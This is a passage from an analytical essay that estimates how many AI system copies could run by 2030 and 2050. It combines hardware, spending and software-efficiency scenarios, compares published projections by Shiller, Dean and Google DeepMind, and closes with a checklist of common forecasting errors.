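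Some gains come from other sources, such as better scheduling and fewer tokens per task, but those have limits too. An 81-fold reduction would leave between 0.6 billion and 4 billion active parameters, which seems difficult but possible. A thousandfold reduction would leave 50 million to 300 million. Anyone forecasting a larger reduction should explain what kind of system could keep GPT-5's ability with so little computing.

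Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that after AI can fully automate AI research, software efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion. The paper converts this range into years of progress using the growth in effective compute for training, which combines hardware with better algorithms, so much of the gain could appear as more capable systems. The range does not show how cheaply a developer could run a system whose ability stays the same.

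### Three combined scenarios

In the scenarios below, the factors change together. The software row gives the total gain by 2050.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 20% a year | 37% a year to 2032, then 25% | 49% a year |
| Spending | Flat | 23% a year to 2030, then 3% | 50% a year to 2030, then 3% |
| Software efficiency | 10-fold | 81-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Copies in 2030, with 2026 compute per copy | 210 million | 810 million | 2.5 billion |
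| Copies in 2050, with 2026 compute per copy | 8 billion | 150 billion | 13 trillion |
| Copies in 2050, with GPT-5's ability | 80 billion | 12 trillion | 13,000 trillion |

The rows with 2026 compute per copy apply if developers use every software gain to improve the system. They are the better guide to how many copies of an advanced system might exist, but even these counts could be too high for the newest systems, which have recently needed more computing each year. The last row shows how cheap it could become to run a system with GPT-5's abilities.

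The high scenario would require a different kind of hardware, an enormous expansion of electricity supply, or both. Dean forecast that AI data centres would need about 29 gigawatts at the end of 2026. This estimate assumes that chips then become another 100 times as energy-efficient, which is about half of Ho and colleagues' central estimate for improvement beyond the H100, because newer chips have already achieved some of it. The middle scenario would then need about 450 gigawatts in 2050, or 13% of the world's present electricity output. The high scenario would need more than ten times the world's present output.

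The number of copies could fall below the low scenario. A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan, or a long international ban on large data centres, could make the count in 2030 lower than today's. Price trends contain no information about how likely such events are.

### What published projections assume

Published projections differ mainly because they measure different things.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts the number of digital minds, meaning AI systems that people might regard as candidates for moral consideration. To qualify, a system needs several of five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. A copy that only translates documents would not count, so there are by definition fewer digital minds than copies.

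Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sets out five scenarios for the combined peak speed of all AI chips. They start from 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 2025, which equals the speed of the 13 million H100 equivalents that, according to Epoch AI, the world added that year.

| Shiller's scenario | Gain in computing per dollar | Growth in chip production | World total in 2050, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
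| Highly conservative | None | None | 10^23 |
| Rather conservative | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2 × 10^24 |
| Moderate | 16-fold | 10-fold | 3 × 10^25 |
| Rather optimistic | 64-fold | 25-fold | 4 × 10^26 |
| Highly optimistic | 512-fold | 50-fold | 3 × 10^27 |

Even the moderate scenario assumes slow progress in chips, with a 16-fold gain over 25 years, or about 12% a year. The world's total still grows 2,500-fold, partly because production rises tenfold and chips accumulate in data centres. Multiplying the 16-fold gain by the tenfold rise in production and by a stock worth about seven years of production gives only about 1,100-fold growth. Shiller's moderate total is about 1,600 times the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. That is close to the 1,500-fold growth in the middle scenario above, which relies much more on better chips and less on spending.

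Shiller then assumes that digital minds use between 0.001% and 10% of peak capacity. The main version of the moderate scenario assumes 0.01% and 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per mind, enough to run the small language model Llama-2 7B at 100 tokens a second. This gives 44 million digital minds in 2030 and 2.3 billion in 2050. If each mind instead uses the computing power of a human brain, put at 10^15 FLOP/s, the 2050 figure drops to about 3 million. The scenarios leave out faster hardware progress driven by AI, so Shiller treats them as lower bounds in that respect.

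Dean's forecast runs only to the end of 2027. He splits the yearly growth in the world's AI computing into a factor of 1.35 from better chips and 1.65 from higher production. In the forecast, the leading company uses only 6% of its computing to run AI researchers, because additional ones would lack the computing for their experiments.

The summary of Dean's forecast gives a million copies at 500 words a second, but his detailed table gives lower figures. For late 2027, the table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, up from 300,000 at 230 tokens early in the year. Since 500 words are about 670 tokens, the summary implies around 2.6 times as much total output as the table. Any later calculation based on the forecast therefore depends on which version it uses.

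*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and partner universities about how AI might develop after it reaches human level, includes a much steeper projection, in which the number of AI copies a developer can run grows tenfold each year. According to 一色 (2026), in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック*, the paper multiplies three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher investment and 3 for better algorithms. It rounds the product, 11.25, to ten. The newsletter ninzaverse describes a matching thought experiment, with a hundred million copies after five years, but describes the tenfold growth as being "for the same cost". The cost is not fixed, because the paper's calculation includes higher investment.

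For a fixed budget, the calculation excludes investment growth, so the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 per year. After five years, 1,000 copies would become about 1.8 million instead of 100 million.

The full calculation has a further problem if the 1,000 copies already occupy all the world's hardware, as i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI* describes. Investment that grows 2.5-fold a year rises almost 100-fold in five years, so starting from about 1% of world output, it would reach roughly all of today's output. The thought experiment works better for a company that starts with a small share of the world's chips, or for a shorter period.

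Exame's *DeepMind traça os quatro caminhos da IA rumo à superinteligência* (2026) adds that computing for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and attributes this to chips, investment and algorithms together. But multiplying the annual growth factors for chips (1.5) and investment (2.5) gives 3.75, so these two seem to account for the fourfold figure without algorithms. Including algorithms gives the tenfold annual rate, which over four years produces the 10,000-fold growth in "effective" computing that Exame also reports.

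An essay by Genewein (2026) in *What comes after AGI?*, also from Google DeepMind, covers one of the paper's topics. According to the Russian report *Что будет после AGI* (2026), the essay gives yearly gains of 1.5-fold in computing per dollar and 3- to 6-fold in training algorithms. Work that needs $1 billion of computing today might then cost $1,000 in ten years. That millionfold drop works out to about fourfold a year, slightly slower than the low end of the two gains combined.

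The essay's "more cautious" estimate is over 1,000 times as many agents by 2030 and over a billion times as many within a decade. The first number is not far above the middle scenario, in which the number of copies with GPT-5's ability grows about 650-fold by 2030. The second is much harder to defend. If algorithms improve threefold a year and computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold, the number of copies grows by a factor of 3.4 million in ten years, and spending would have to rise almost 300-fold to reach a billion. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, spending need not rise, but software alone would have to cut the compute per copy by a factor of 60 million. Moreover, the range for algorithms describes training, and a training method that needs less compute does not necessarily produce a model that needs less compute to run.

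| Projection | What grows | What one unit is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiller, moderate | Chips, production and the accumulated stock | A digital mind, with 0.01% of peak capacity for all of them | 2.3 billion in 2050 |
| Dean, detailed table | One company's hardware and software | A copy at 430 tokens a second | 600,000 in late 2027 |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Chips, investment and algorithms | A human-level system | From 1,000 to 100 million in five years |
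| *Что будет после AGI* | Chips, algorithms and investment | An agent of comparable quality | Over a billion times as many in ten years |

### A checklist of common errors

- Counting a gain twice. Gundlach and colleagues' threefold software gain is what remains after they remove a 30% yearly improvement in hardware. A forecaster who combines it with 37% counts an extra 5% each year, or 23% by 2030. The software figure should first be recalculated as 3 × 1.30 / 1.37, or about 2.85.

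- Treating a one-off gain as a rate. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's total grows 47-fold from 2025 to 2030, partly because the 2025 figure leaves out chips from earlier years. Repeating that growth in every five-year period to 2050 would give a 240-million-fold increase instead of 2,500-fold. Price wars, shorter number formats and larger shares for one company need the same care.

- Mixing peak and achieved speed. A chip's specification gives its peak speed, so a count based on chip sales has to include utilisation. At 5% utilisation, leaving it out makes the count 20 times too high. The training-run method starts from operations that the hardware actually performed, so it needs only the ratio of inference utilisation to training utilisation. Applying the full 5% there would make the count too low.

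- Taking capacity for use. In Shiller's moderate scenario, all the world's chips at peak speed could run 23 trillion small digital minds in 2050. Shiller's separate forecast of demand, which adds up uses such as virtual friends, assistants and game characters, has a median of 1.3 billion, with 91 billion as the high estimate. Shiller concludes that computing is unlikely to be the main limit for most of these uses. A forecast of how many copies people will actually run therefore also needs evidence about what the copies can do, who will pay for them and how many people will want them.
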